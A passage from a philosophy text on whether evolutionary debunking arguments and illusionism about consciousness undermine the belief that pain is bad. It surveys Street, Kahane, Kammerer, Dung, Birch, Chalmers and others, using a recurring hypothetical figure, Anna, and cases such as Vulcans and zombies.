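Street concludes that realism is false, not that people should give up their evolved values. She calls the sceptical result far-fetched, and thinks breaking one's bones is bad and that we are well aware of it. On the antirealist view she sketches, a value judgement is true for a person if it would survive scrutiny in light of that person's other value judgements, whatever caused them. If Anna cares about the man in the ward and her concern survives this scrutiny, she has a reason to help him, and the evolutionary history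 of her concern does not discredit it.

Street denies that a fully coherent Anna who did not care would still have that reason. Her antirealism thus supports premise (5), that welfare-based values have force only for minds that share them. Evolution is only her evidence for antirealism. Katzke's *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* discusses an uncomfortable consequence of her view, that a perfectly coherent Caligula who loved torture above everything would have most reason to torture people. Street accepts this, and adds that most real human beings have no such reasons.

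### Whether pain is an exception

A realist might reply that pain is a special case. On this view, evolution made burns hurt because this kept animals away from fire, but pain is bad by its nature, whatever anyone thinks of it. Street regards this as one of the strongest temptations towards realism and answers it with a separate argument. She considers only whether pain gives the person who feels it a reason to stop it. She thinks that if realism fails in that case, it will also fail for other people's reasons to stop it.

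Street's argument depends on whether a sensation has to bother someone in order to be pain. If it does not, a patient could take medication that stops a painful sensation from bothering him, and then, in Street's example, a miracle drug that makes him enjoy it. A realist would have to insist that the sensation still gives him a reason to get rid of it, which is hard to believe. If the sensation comes from a broken leg, he should let the leg heal because he needs to walk, and losing the sensation will be a minor loss. The realist also faces the original dilemma again, because he has to explain why nearly everyone dislikes the sensations that are supposed to be bad whether or not anyone dislikes them. Natural selection already explains the dislike, since creatures that enjoyed breaking their bones would leave few descendants.

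Now suppose that a sensation is pain only if the creature that has it feels it as something to avoid or stop. Realists can then still claim that pain is bad, but its badness depends at least partly on the creature's attitude. Street concludes that realists cannot exempt pain from her argument.

Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, objects that she runs together four states of mind:

- disliking a sensation;
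- feeling moved to stop it;
- believing that there is a reason to stop it;
- believing that it is bad.

Pain cannot require either belief, because then animals without concepts would never feel pain. It may well require the dislike or the urge, which realists never denied. Parfit's account of pain explicitly includes dislike, and Thomas Nagel's includes an involuntary desire to be rid of the sensation. Skarsaune prefers to define realism as the view that facts about value do not depend on our beliefs or judgements. On this definition, a person in pain who judges that the pain is not bad is usually mistaken.

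This dispute is only partly about the word "realism". Even if Street is right about pain, the attitude that makes the man's pain bad is his own, not Anna's. Street's argument about pain therefore does not show that his suffering matters to Anna's decision only if Anna cares about it. Street has to rely on her more general case against realism to show that.

### Skarsaune's answer to the dilemma

Skarsaune asks what would follow if pleasure were usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad, and what would follow if this were false. He does not choose between saying that there is a relation and that there is none.

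Natural selection made people enjoy things that helped them reproduce, such as food, sex and their children's welfare, and it made harmful things such as injuries painful. People tend to value what they enjoy and disvalue what hurts them. If pain is usually bad, then their belief that breaking a leg is bad is true, because breaking a leg is painful. Their ancestors did not have to detect this truth to survive. By making a broken leg painful, evolution both made it bad and disposed people to think it bad. Skarsaune calls this a pre-established harmony, a phrase borrowed from the philosopher David Enoch, who gives a similar argument that starts from the premise that survival is good.

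If the claim is instead false, then the fact that an aspirin would stop a headache is not normally a reason to take one, and root-canal surgery is not normally better with an anaesthetic than without. That would make so many ordinary beliefs about value false that realists would have to accept widespread error regardless of any argument from evolution.

The harmony covers only beliefs that come from pleasure and pain. Skarsaune thinks other evolved tendencies are easier to overcome. For example, Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject the idea that outsiders deserve worse treatment. He concedes that evolution may have misled us in such areas, and that a realist must accept some risk of error.

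Kahane points out that this shows only that if pain is bad, evolution has not misled us about it. To defend the belief that pain is bad, a realist has to assume it is true while answering someone who doubts that we could know it. This looks circular, but forbidding the assumption may be worse. Katzke quotes an analogy of Parfit's in which a despot demands proof that a clock is right and forbids any assumption about what time it is. Nobody could meet the demand, but that would not be evidence that the clock was wrong.

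The philosopher Katia Vavova, as Katzke explains, uses this thought to raise a problem for debunkers. A debunker might say that people should give up any belief they have no independent reason to think true. But then people would also have to stop trusting their eyes, since nobody can check perception without relying on perception. A debunker might instead make the weaker claim that people should give up a belief when they have good reason to think it mistaken. She would then need evidence that evolution has led people away from the moral truth, and she cannot have that evidence without some idea of what the moral truth is.

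Katzke replies on Street's behalf that she can borrow from her realist opponents the idea that what is true differs from what was useful to believe. Realists already accept this because they think morality is more than spreading one's genes, so Katzke concludes that their position undermines itself.

This is a good reply against most moral beliefs, but it is weaker against the belief that pain is bad. A realist can consistently think that morality and reproductive success often conflict but happen to align on whether burns are bad for the people who have them. Skarsaune explains why they would align. But his starting claim is about what is bad for the person in pain. It does not give Anna a reason to help the man, so her belief that a stranger's pain should matter to her needs a separate defence.

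### Whether impartial concern escapes

One such defence comes from de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They begin with a problem from Sidgwick, who thought it rational both to pursue one's own good and to give everyone's good equal weight, but could not say which should take priority when the two conflict. They argue that evolution settles the matter in favour of impartiality. Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, sets out their case for universal benevolence, the principle that each person should regard anyone else's good as much as their own, roughly as follows.

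Natural selection can explain why people hold beliefs that conflict with universal benevolence, such as the belief that it is acceptable to favour themselves and their families. Those beliefs helped their ancestors reproduce.

Belief in universal benevolence would have been a handicap, since anyone who acted on it would have spent time and resources helping strangers survive.

The belief that suffering matters probably arose for some reason other than its usefulness for survival. The ability to reason evolved because it solved practical problems, and once people had it, they could also discover truths that didn't help them survive.

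(d) So evolution discredits partiality and leaves universal benevolence standing.

From here de Lazari-Radek and Singer move to utilitarianism, the view that we ought to maximise well-being, no matter whose it is. If they are right, the six-step argument is almost backwards. Premise (1) would be false of the widest kind of concern, because that concern would come from reasoning, and we might expect better reasoners to have more of it.

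Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, doubts that the contrast is so sharp. Natural selection should favour people who care about themselves and their relatives. Rational egoism, which counts only one's own good, is about as far from that as universal benevolence is. An egoist can add that arithmetic was also useful to our ancestors, and that this does not cast doubt on 7 + 5 = 12. De Lazari-Radek and Singer appeal to the convergence of major traditions, including Judaism, Confucianism and Buddhism. Crisp replies that these mostly teach kindness within roles and reciprocal relationships, and that many of them approve of some self-love.

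Still, Crisp has come to lean towards their view. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants throw value away for no reason, and another whose inhabitants sacrifice their own good for others and do not care whose good it is. The first group seems to him more open to the charge of irrationality. He also thinks that egoism depends on a common-sense idea of personal identity that we might reject on reflection. These reasons to prefer impartiality have little to do with evolution.

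Kahane raises the most damaging objection. Universal benevolence requires Anna to give equal weight to everyone's good, but it does not specify what that good is. Before she can act on it, she has to know, for example, that pain is bad for people. That belief is among the easiest beliefs about value to explain by natural selection. If an evolutionary explanation discredits the belief that one may favour one's own children, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad. The only accounts of the good life left would be those with no plausible evolutionary explanation, such as ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths or celibate communion with God. A utilitarian who accepted one of these accounts would have reason to give the man in the ward morphine only if it helped him live that kind of life.

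De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that reflection independently confirms that pain is bad, or that we may rely on our conviction that it is. But Kahane observes that people who favour their own children can say the same about their conviction. He does not himself think that suffering is harmless, but he advises utilitarians to stop using evolutionary arguments against other views, because those arguments also count against their own values.

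### Bramble's order of events

Bramble replies that the belief that pain is bad is hard to discredit on evolutionary grounds, because it would have given our ancestors little advantage. An animal that hates pain already has a strong motive to avoid injury. Believing that pain is bad for it would add little to that motive, and might even do harm if it made the animal so intent on relief that it neglected its young.

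A debunker can still argue that people may believe pain is bad because they hate it, and hate it because hating it kept their ancestors from injury. Bramble replies that this explanation assumes that injuries already hurt when animals came to hate pain. The earliest creatures capable of pain may instead have hated it before injury caused it. Those that happened, through mutation, to feel pain when injured would have avoided injury better and left more offspring. Evolution would not then have produced the hatred, and a realist could explain it by saying that pain really is bad and that even simple creatures can tell.

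He acknowledges that the hatred of pain and pain's link with injury could have evolved together, in which case the debunker would succeed. He finds this implausible because any feeling could then have served the same purpose, whereas pain seems to deserve the hatred and not to be an arbitrary feeling that animals came to hate.

This argument is ingenious, but it is speculation about the minds of very remote ancestors, and Bramble concedes in a note that the original hatred of pain might have some explanation that involves neither usefulness nor objective badness. Parfit's view that a sensation counts as pain only when the creature dislikes it offers one such explanation. If he is right, the first creatures to feel pain necessarily disliked it, and they need not have perceived any fact about value. Bramble's remaining point, that pain seems to merit hatred, rests on what pain is like, not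 on when it evolved.

### Knowing that pain is bad by having it

Many people would say they learned that pain is bad by being in pain, not from a theory or an instinct. If they are right, evolution may explain why people feel pain, but it does not discredit what they learn from it, just as the evolution of the eye does not discredit what people see.

Katz, in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, defends a version of this. Some philosophers think that moral judgements project our feelings onto the world. People feel disgust at an act, for instance, and take the act itself to have a property of wrongness. Katz cannot see how people could make this mistake about suffering, because the feeling itself is what they judge to be bad. He suggests that the brain state, the experience and its badness may be one thing described in three ways. Believing in the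 badness would then add nothing to the world that science describes, and Street could not object that realism is less simple.

Katz also offers an evolutionary history that would support these beliefs. Young mammals need food, warmth and care, and selection favoured those that displayed their distress in ways a parent could read. Adults in social species could then use the same signals with one another. The brain mechanisms for perceiving one's own emotions seem to overlap considerably with those for perceiving other people's. So when Anna winces at the footage, her reaction may carry accurate information about the man. Katz even suspects that evolution discredits the habit of giving special weight to oneself and one's group, since people feel pleasure and pain before they learn to distinguish themselves from others.

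He presents this as his favourite story, not an established one, and leaves part of the question to neuroscience. Researchers have found signs that the dopamine systems involved in wanting things are separate from the systems that make them pleasant. A person with an addiction may crave a drug and then not enjoy taking it. This fits his view that what matters is how an experience feels, not whether it satisfies a desire. But it does not show that the feeling has value, which brain scans alone could not settle.

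Kahane answers the appeal to experience in a note. People may know by introspection that they are in pain and what the pain is like, but that doesn't amount to knowing by introspection that the pain is bad. For a realist, the badness of pain is presumably a necessary truth, and it is unclear how anyone could learn a necessary truth by attending to a sensation. Natural selection would also have disposed people in pain to believe that their pain is bad, so they might mistake this disposition for an observation. The philosopher François Kammerer goes further and challenges introspection about consciousness itself.

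Kahane's objection is strong, because someone in pain cannot tell from the experience alone what they are observing and what they are disposed to think. The appeal to experience works better as a challenge to the sceptic. If someone with a burned hand accepts that belief in the badness of pain is unjustified, they have to ask whether it is therefore unreasonable to run the hand under cold water. Few people would conclude that it is, and an argument that leads to that conclusion probably has a faulty premise.

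### What a painkiller is for

In *Why Take Painkillers?*, Bain (2017) argues that unpleasant pain is bad for the person who has it, apart from anything it leads to. People take painkillers because pain is unpleasant, not to prevent damage to their bodies, and that seems a perfectly good reason. Bain accepts that unpleasant pain is also often useful, and that people who cannot feel pain die young.

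Bain opposes the view that pain is bad only because of its effects. On one such theory, pain is bad because it interrupts a person's plans. Bain imagines someone crying out during brief but terrible torture that he cannot stand it. Surely the reordering of his goals is not what he cannot stand. In a second example, Stan knows that he will die painlessly within minutes and is spending them walking barefoot on a beach, waiting for the last moment of the sunset. In one version he steps on a sharp stone. It hurts intensely for an instant, does no damage and doesn't upset him, but it draws his attention to his foot and he misses the moment. In the other version, a rustle in the bushes distracts him and he misses it in the same way. The first version seems slightly worse for Stan, and the only relevant difference is the pain.

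These cases are good evidence that people object to how pain feels and not just to its consequences. They would not persuade a debunker, who can say that evolution also gave us this reaction to Stan. But they make the debunker's task harder. Besides explaining why people avoid injury, the debunker has to explain a dislike of harmless pain in a man with minutes to live, and then show why the origin of that dislike should make it inappropriate.

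Bain's own theory complicates the claim that having pain reveals its badness. He thinks that an unpleasant pain represents some condition of the body, such as damage, as bad for the person. If this is right, the man in the ward feels that the state of his skin is bad for him, and it is a further fact that his pain is bad for him too. Critics ask why bad news about one's body should itself be bad, and say that on this theory taking a painkiller would be like shooting the messenger. Bain replies that his theory can explain the badness, and that rival theories, which explain unpleasantness by a desire not to have the pain, have trouble doing so.

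### Pain that does not bother anyone

People with pain asymbolia report pain that does not bother them. Street mentions similar reports from patients who had suffered terribly before receiving certain drugs or operations. Afterward, they said they still felt the same sensation but no longer minded it.

Such reports are a problem for the view that the bare sensation of pain shows itself to be bad, because these people apparently have the sensation and find nothing bad in it. A defender of the view could reply that they have lost the ability to notice its badness, as a colour-blind person fails to notice that a berry is red. But the berry can still poison a colour-blind person, and it is hard to say what harm the unnoticed badness would do to someone who is entirely comfortable.

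A better reply is that experience teaches people about unpleasantness. For this reason, Bain restricts his claims to unpleasant pain and sets the pains of asymbolia aside. On the definition Street favours, a sensation stops being pain as soon as it stops bothering the person. On either description, patients with asymbolia are not an example of suffering that is not bad, because in this respect they are not suffering.

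The drawback of this reply is that it reintroduces the sufferer's reaction. If the same sensation can be terrible one day and not matter to the patient the next, then part of what was terrible was that the patient minded it. Street will take this as support for her view that attitudes make pain bad. Katz would answer that liking or disliking an experience, in the relevant sense, is part of how it feels, not a separate judgment about it. Evidence from asymbolia doesn't settle their disagreement, since both expect the badness to disappear when the unpleasantness does.

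### Losing a belief and losing a desire

Suppose the debunkers are right, and Anna gives up her belief that the man's pain is bad independently of anyone's attitudes because she accepts that she has no justification for it. She would not necessarily stop wanting his pain to end.

On Hume's account, correcting a belief changes only the desires that depend on it, so debunking would change Anna's concern only if her concern depends on the debunked belief. If she wants to help only because she thinks morality objectively demands it, losing that belief may well leave her with no motive. But if she simply wants him not to hurt, her concern depends on the belief that he is hurting, which the debunkers do not dispute. Bramble's remark about hating pain also applies here, since someone who already has the aversion gets little extra motivation from believing that its object is bad. Darwin gave Cobbe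 a similar answer when he hoped that few people's belief in the permanence of virtue had "so weak a tenure".

If Anna decides that she may as well delete her concern for the man because it has no objective backing, the same argument applies to whatever desire led her to delete it. If she wants a quieter mind, evolution presumably shaped that wish too. She would therefore need some reason other than evolutionary origin to put her wish for comfort above her concern for the man.

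There is a little experimental evidence on whether views about moral truth affect helping. *Moral Realism as Moral Motivation* (2013), by the psychologists Liane Young and A. J. Durwin, describes a street canvasser collecting for a charity for impoverished children. The canvasser prompted some passers-by to think of morality as objective and others to think of it as not objective, while a third group served as a control. People who got the realist prompt were twice as likely to donate as those in either other group. In a second experiment, online participants who got the realist prompt said they would give more to a charity of their choice than those who got the antirealist one.

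This suggests that thinking of morality as objective can encourage generosity. It offers less support for Cobbe's fear, because in the street experiment the antirealist prompt did not reduce donations below those of the control group. Psychologists have also failed to replicate many effects of brief prompts like these, so two experiments by one team are weak evidence either way. Reading a brief prompt is also very different from becoming convinced, after long thought, that nothing is bad independently of what people care about. To learn how that conviction affects concern for suffering, researchers would have to follow people who had come to hold it and see whether they went on helping.

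## Whether consciousness can be left out of ethics

Anna's wish to help the man in the burns ward depends on her belief that he is hurting. The evolutionary debunkers do not dispute that belief, but some materialists do, or at least they dispute what most people mean by it. Materialists hold that a mind consists entirely of ordinary physical processes, and some of them think that conscious experience either does not exist or is very different from how it seems. A careful reasoner who held one of these views could come to dismiss consciousness as unimportant. Under premise (3) of the six-step argument, concern will weaken when minds do this.

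### Two kinds of illusionism

Weak illusionists think phenomenal consciousness exists but is not as it seems, like a straight stick that looks bent when half of it is under water. On their view, the man's pain is real, but it is a process in his brain and only seems to him to be non-physical. Strong illusionists think phenomenal consciousness does not exist at all, like the water that appears to lie on a hot, dry road. They agree that the man's nerves are firing, that he can attend to nothing else and that he desperately wants relief. But when he turns his attention inward, he takes this state to have a raw feel, and they think nothing has such a feel.

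In *Ethics without sentience* (2022), Kammerer explains how a materialist ends up with one of these views. The sciences have explained so much about the mind that we have good reason to think it is wholly physical. Yet experience does not seem physical, and it is hard to see how any description of neurons could add up to the feeling of a burn. A materialist who is convinced that no physical process could be that feeling has to deny that the feeling exists, while one who thinks it is a physical process has to admit that it doesn't seem like one.

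Illusionists can accept that people suffer. *Defending Sentientism* points out that two leading illusionists, Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett, do accept this and deny only that suffering is what people ordinarily take it to be. Strong illusionism implies that there is no suffering if suffering has a phenomenal feel by definition, but there is plenty of it if the word covers whatever state people are really in when they say they are in agony. Frankish calls such states "quasi-phenomenal".

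Kammerer argues against the view that sentience gives a being a special moral status, where moral status means mattering for one's own sake. He compares the authority of consciousness in ethics to that of God's will, which people agreed they must obey while disagreeing about what it was. If God turned out to be the whole of nature, or some aliens running a simulation, the old reasons for obedience would no longer hold. Kammerer thinks something similar follows if consciousness turns out to be a brain process. He answers strong illusionists who still think consciousness matters with the short argument that what does not exist cannot give anyone moral status. He offers weak illusionists two longer arguments, and he thinks both also apply to quasi-phenomenal states.

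### No fact about who is conscious

Suppose human consciousness is a kind of broadcasting, in which the brain makes information available to memory, decision-making and speech at once. A rabbit's brain may also broadcast information, but in a different way and not to any system for speech. If weak illusionism is true, nothing fits the picture of experience that people get from introspection, not even human broadcasting, so that picture can't be used to tell whether the rabbit is conscious. The word "conscious" then refers to whatever is going on in human brains when people take themselves to be having experiences, and the rabbit has something partly like it. Kammerer thinks that in many such cases even complete knowledge of the animal's brain would not settle whether it is conscious, and people could only decide how to use the word.

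Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

(a) For many creatures, there is no fact about whether they are conscious.

(b) If consciousness is what gives a creature moral status, there is then no fact about whether these creatures have it.

(c) But moral status cannot be indeterminate on that scale, because people would have to settle their duties by an arbitrary choice of words.

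(d) So consciousness is not what gives a creature moral status.

Much of the support for (a) comes from other philosophers. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, traces the problem to a popular position called type-B materialism. Its supporters hold that experience is physical, but that nobody could deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts alone. Birch cites an experiment in which a researcher injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. The octopuses groomed the injured spot, but stopped when given a local anaesthetic. They came to prefer chambers where they had received the anaesthetic and to avoid those where they had been injured. This is good evidence that an octopus represents injury as bad, but one can still ask whether it feels anything.

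Birch argues that conscious states in humans have two properties that always occur together. F is a functional property, such as broadcasting information, and N is the neural mechanism that does this in humans. N probably involves the neocortex, in which case only mammals have it, but an octopus might still have F. People learn what consciousness is from their own case, where F and N are always both present, so nothing in their use of the concept makes it refer to one rather than the other. An octopus with F but not N may well be conscious if the concept refers to F, but is not if the concept refers to N. Type-B materialists therefore seem forced to say that there is no answer to whether such an octopus is conscious.

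Birch borrows an analogy from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. A woman often calls a place "that sort of neighbourhood", and where she lives, every place she describes this way has both little poverty and few guns. In a country where the two do not go together, it is unclear which places she would mean, but someone could take her there and listen to what she said. No similar test is possible for an octopus, because nobody can experience its mental states from the inside and report whether they are "that sort of state".

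Birch worries much less about ordinary vagueness. The neocortex evolved gradually, so at some point our ancestors had something that was neither clearly a neocortex nor clearly not one. Few living species, if any, are borderline in this way. Indeterminacy between F and N, by contrast, could affect birds, fish, insects and octopuses, and perhaps future machines. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, report that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that insects are sentient and that AI systems soon might be. If Birch is right about type-B materialism and materialism about the mind is true, the question of whether they are sentient may in some cases have no answer.

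People would still have to decide how to treat these animals, and Birch considers several rules they might follow. One lets each person choose whether to count an indeterminate creature as conscious, as long as they are consistent afterwards. Another requires everyone to treat such a creature the same as a conscious one whenever it might suffer, even if this means sacrificing a creature that is definitely conscious. Two more rules also protect indeterminate creatures, but give those that are definitely conscious either absolute priority or some extra weight. Birch finds all four rules troubling. He imagines a species of bird that evolves human-level intelligence and forms a concept of consciousness from its own case. That concept would be indeterminate between F and the mechanism behind F in birds' brains, so the birds could discount humans under any rule that lets us discount birds.

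Anna could reason like one of these birds. Her mind now runs on a computer, so if she has F, she has it without N. If she formed a new concept of consciousness from her present states, it would be unclear whether the concept applied to the man in the ward. She might then give his agony less weight because his brain is made of cells, which would be a very bad reason. Humans, though, have no such doubt about the man. He has both F and N, so he is conscious whichever of them the human word "conscious" refers to. Kammerer's argument affects his moral status only if whatever gives him that status must also settle whether every other creature has it.

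### Dung's reply and the twins called Bob

Dung answers that materialists can avoid widespread indeterminacy by adopting type-A materialism instead of type-B. Type-A materialists hold that anyone who knew all the physical facts could in principle work out who is conscious, because the concept of consciousness is ultimately functional or physical. People believe, for example, that a system is not conscious if it only looks up its responses in a table. Dung thinks that such beliefs could narrow down what "consciousness" refers to, much as the description of a clear, odourless liquid that freezes at 0°C helps to pick out H₂O. Some borderline cases would remain, but ethics has these anyway. If someone has a duty to give $10 a month to charity but no duty to give a million, there will be amounts in between for which it is indeterminate whether they have a duty to give.

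Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, doubts that shared beliefs can settle whether "consciousness" refers to F or N. Many people find it intuitive that they would stay conscious if silicon parts that did the same work gradually replaced their neurons, which suggests that consciousness is F. Many also find it intuitive that a nation of people would not become conscious by passing messages in imitation of a brain, which suggests that it is N. The belief that consciousness is one definite thing does not settle the question either. Kammerer imagines that he regularly meets a man called Bob, who is really identical twins, Elias and Ernest, taking turns. He is sure that Bob is one person, but his certainty does not make the name refer to Elias rather than Ernest.

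Kammerer has the better case on this point. As he says, if everyone's concept of consciousness were rich enough to settle such questions, philosophers would disagree far less about which creatures are conscious. Dung himself argued in an earlier article that illusionism casts doubt on the idea that consciousness is all-or-nothing.

Another reason Dung gives for rejecting type-B materialism is that it conflicts with two claims he thinks we should keep, that consciousness matters morally and that moral status is definite. Birch is more cautious, and says that rejecting a theory of mind because its implications for ethics are bleak would be wishful thinking, although we may hope the theory is false. Dung could reply that we have evidence that consciousness matters morally and don't merely wish it did, but he would then need evidence that survives Kammerer's other argument.

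Premise (c) is weaker than (a). Kammerer expects many readers to accept it but admits that he does not defend it fully. It would be uncomfortable if there were no fact about how much weight an octopus's interests deserve, but that does not show that there is one. Dung also points out that if materialism is true, anything else that might give a creature moral status, such as preferences or rationality, will have borderline cases too. This makes it harder to justify requiring consciousness, but not the alternatives, to be free of borderline cases, though the alternatives may have fewer of them than Birch describes for consciousness.

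### Whether introspection can be trusted about pain

Kammerer suspects that his second argument, the argument from justification, is the more serious one because it assumes less. Most people are surer that pain is bad than of almost any other claim about value, and they think they can confirm it by attending to their own pain. But if either form of illusionism is true, people who attend to their pain mistakenly take it to be non-physical and immediately known. Kammerer asks why we should trust introspection about the badness of pain if it misleads us about what pain is.

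His argument removes or weakens a reason for believing that pain is bad, but he does not claim to show that pain is harmless. The belief is left in much the same position as other moral convictions, which have often been mistaken. Most ancient Greeks, for example, saw nothing intrinsically wrong with slavery. The argument would also apply if there were a definite fact about which creatures are conscious. Suppose scientists identified consciousness with one brain process that every animal either has or lacks. We could still ask why this process should matter so much more than the unconscious processes most like it.

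Dung replies that introspection is unreliable about some things and reliable about others. When the man in the ward judges that he is in pain, he is almost certainly right, and materialists do not usually doubt it. The mistaken judgements all present experience as non-physical, but the judgement that pain is bad does not. Dung, following Luke Muehlhauser, thinks it amounts to "Whatever this is, this is really bad", and "this" could be a brain process. He also thinks that particular cases support the moral importance of experience without relying on introspection. For instance, it is better to have an operation under anaesthetic, even leaving aside any lasting effects of the pain. It is also bad if a paralysed patient who is awake feels unhappy, but nobody has that worry about a patient in a coma.

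Kammerer answers that even a limited failure of introspection seriously weakens a belief that seemed beyond doubt. Similarly, a single error in the Bible would undermine the belief that it is infallible, but not the belief that it contains some historical truth. He also suggests that people felt so sure that pain is bad partly because they thought they knew their pain directly, which is one of the introspective mistakes.

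Kammerer also objects that Dung defends too modest a claim. Dung argues that experience sometimes matters in its own right, while Kammerer is attacking the claim that conscious states matter far more than their closest unconscious counterparts. To support that stronger claim, introspection would have to show that experience has a special value that sets it apart from everything else in the brain. That judgement would resemble the ones illusionists reject, which also set experience apart. Kammerer concedes that this comparison will not end the dispute, since Dung can point to other similarities. He also leaves open how much justification is lost.

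The modest claim may still be enough for Anna. To have a reason to help the man, she only needs to know that his pain is bad, not that it matters more than an unconscious version of it would. Similarly, someone who says "whatever was in that glass has made me ill" can be right without knowing any chemistry, and learning what was in the glass does not make her less ill. The comparison is imperfect, because doctors can check independently whether she is ill, while it is hard to think of an independent check on whether pain is bad. Illusionism is therefore a poor reason to stop believing that pain is bad, though it is a good reason not to be certain of it.

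Anyone who rejects materialism escapes both arguments. Dualists hold that experience is something beyond the physical. Russellian monists hold that experience, or something that gives rise to it, is part of the inner nature of matter, which physics does not describe. On both views consciousness can be just as it seems, so there is a definite property for the word to refer to, and introspection could be right about its value. Birch notes that Russellian monists may face indeterminacy again when they explain how the basic ingredients of experience combine into the experience of a whole animal. Kammerer mentions that integrated information theory, which is sometimes interpreted as materialist, also avoids indeterminacy, since it assigns a definite degree of consciousness to everything. But it is a strange guide to who matters, because it implies that some very simple physical networks are more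 conscious than human beings.

Materialists cannot avoid Kammerer's argument as easily, but they need not accept its conclusion. He has good grounds for thinking that the word "conscious" has no definite reference outside the human case. He gives much less support for the claims that moral status must always be definite and that people who are wrong about the nature of pain are likely to be wrong about its badness.

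### Vulcans

Another way to ask what matters about a mind is to imagine minds with parts missing. A philosophical Vulcan, named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, consciously perceives, thinks and acts but has no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Anna could use her emotional controls to become one. No known human is a Vulcan. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no pain and little or no fear or sadness, but she isn't a Vulcan because she has plenty of pleasant experiences.

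Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. He also thinks Vulcans matter about as much as humans, and he supports this by considering people whose feelings are extremely faint. If these people matter as much as anyone else but Vulcans do not, a tiny difference in feeling makes an enormous moral difference. If they matter only a little, then real people with a narrow emotional range would seem to matter less than others, which Chalmers also finds monstrous.

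One can resist this by accepting the sharp line. Things can go slightly well or badly for a person with faint feelings, but perhaps they can't go well or badly at all for a Vulcan. Shepherd (2024) recounts in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* that the philosopher David DeGrazia takes this view of imaginary angels who act rightly without feeling anything. DeGrazia thinks that angels with no feelings about whether they succeed have nothing at stake.

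Declan Smithies, in a 2025 reply to Chalmers, likewise argues that without feelings there are no justifying reasons to act. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, though he has no interest in music or news. Smithies thinks the man has no good reason to turn them on and doesn't really want to. Chalmers answers that Vulcans are different because they think their goals are important. A Vulcan may work for years on a scientific problem, or look after her family, because she judges it worth doing. Chalmers also cites the evidence, which Katz used for a different purpose, that the brain has separate systems for wanting and liking.

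Even if Chalmers is right about Vulcans, that would not show that suffering matters any less, because Vulcans do not suffer. He is confident that a capacity for pleasure or suffering is enough for moral status, and denies only that it is necessary. His argument threatens hedonism about welfare and any other view on which only pleasant and unpleasant experience counts. It may also matter in practice, because he thinks engineers could build conscious AI systems before they build ones with feelings. If only suffering counted, it would not matter how people treated such systems.

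Chalmers is less sure about simpler creatures. Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor whose only experience is occasional brightness. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to give it partial moral status, but admits that the intuition is weak. He is most attracted to the view that any kind of consciousness brings partial moral status and that conscious thought brings full moral status.

### Zombies

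In philosophy, a zombie is a being that functions like a human but has no conscious experience. Chalmers imagines a runaway trolley to test whether zombies matter morally. If the trolley will hit either one conscious human or one zombie, he is sure that we should save the human. He would also save one human over five zombies, though with less confidence. When the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, his intuitions are unclear, but in practice he would let the chicken die.

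He would do so partly because he might be wrong about zombies. Let *p* be the probability that a zombie matters as much as a chicken. Saving *n* zombies is then worth at least as much, in expectation, as saving *p* × *n* chickens. If *p* is one in a thousand, saving a thousand zombies is worth at least as much as saving the chicken. A planet holds far more than a thousand zombies.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks it would be plainly wrong to dissect a robot child while its mother begged for its life, even if neither had any conscious experience. Uriah Kriegel objects that Kagan's description invites readers to imagine a desperate mother when the story contains only metal plates. This is a real difficulty, because it is hard to picture a mother pleading for her child without imagining that she feels something, and we may be reacting to feelings she is not supposed to have.

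Shepherd argues that anyone who thinks Vulcans matter has some reason to think zombies matter too. Vulcans have rich experience and zombies have none, but this difference may not be enough to explain why Vulcans would have moral status and zombies would not. A creature whose only experience is of slight brightness seems to have no special value, and it is unclear why adding more experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant would change this.

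Birch suggests that a Vulcan matters because it consciously registers whether its projects succeed. Shepherd answers that a zombie can register this unconsciously, and Birch leaves open why registering it consciously should be special. Shepherd thinks a more promising idea is that consciousness puts the Vulcan in direct contact with things of value. But knowledge is also a form of contact with them, and in his view a zombie could know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble. If the Vulcan matters because it has plans and goals, the zombie matters for the same reason.

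Chalmers suggests, speculatively by his own account, that friendship, knowledge and success are valuable only for a being to whom they mean something, and that things mean something only to a conscious being. This comes close to restating the intuition that zombies do not matter. One can also run Shepherd's argument in reverse. Someone who is certain that zombies do not matter, and who finds no important difference between them and Vulcans, may conclude that Vulcans do not matter either and that feeling is what counts.

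Strong illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness does not exist. If they are right, every human being is a zombie in this sense, including the man in the ward. They must therefore accept either that nobody matters or that a being can matter without phenomenal consciousness.

### Desire without experience

In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) explains how a being without experience could matter. He assumes that it is good for an individual to get what it wants, and that any individual for whom something can be good has welfare. He argues that some individuals with no capacity for consciousness have desires of the relevant kind, and therefore have welfare. Earlier philosophers had reached similar conclusions, but Mogensen thinks they relied on too simple a version of the desire theory. Showing that these individuals also have moral status takes a further argument,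 though a short one for anybody who thinks we should care about others because their lives can go well or badly.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Mogensen for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the opposing intuition that one should care only about beings with a point of view. A desire theorist could add a similar condition to the theory. Parfit imagined sympathising with a seriously ill stranger, wanting him to recover and never learning that he did. It is hard to believe that the stranger's recovery would make Parfit's own life go better. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* therefore proposes that people benefit from getting what they want only if they are aware of getting it.

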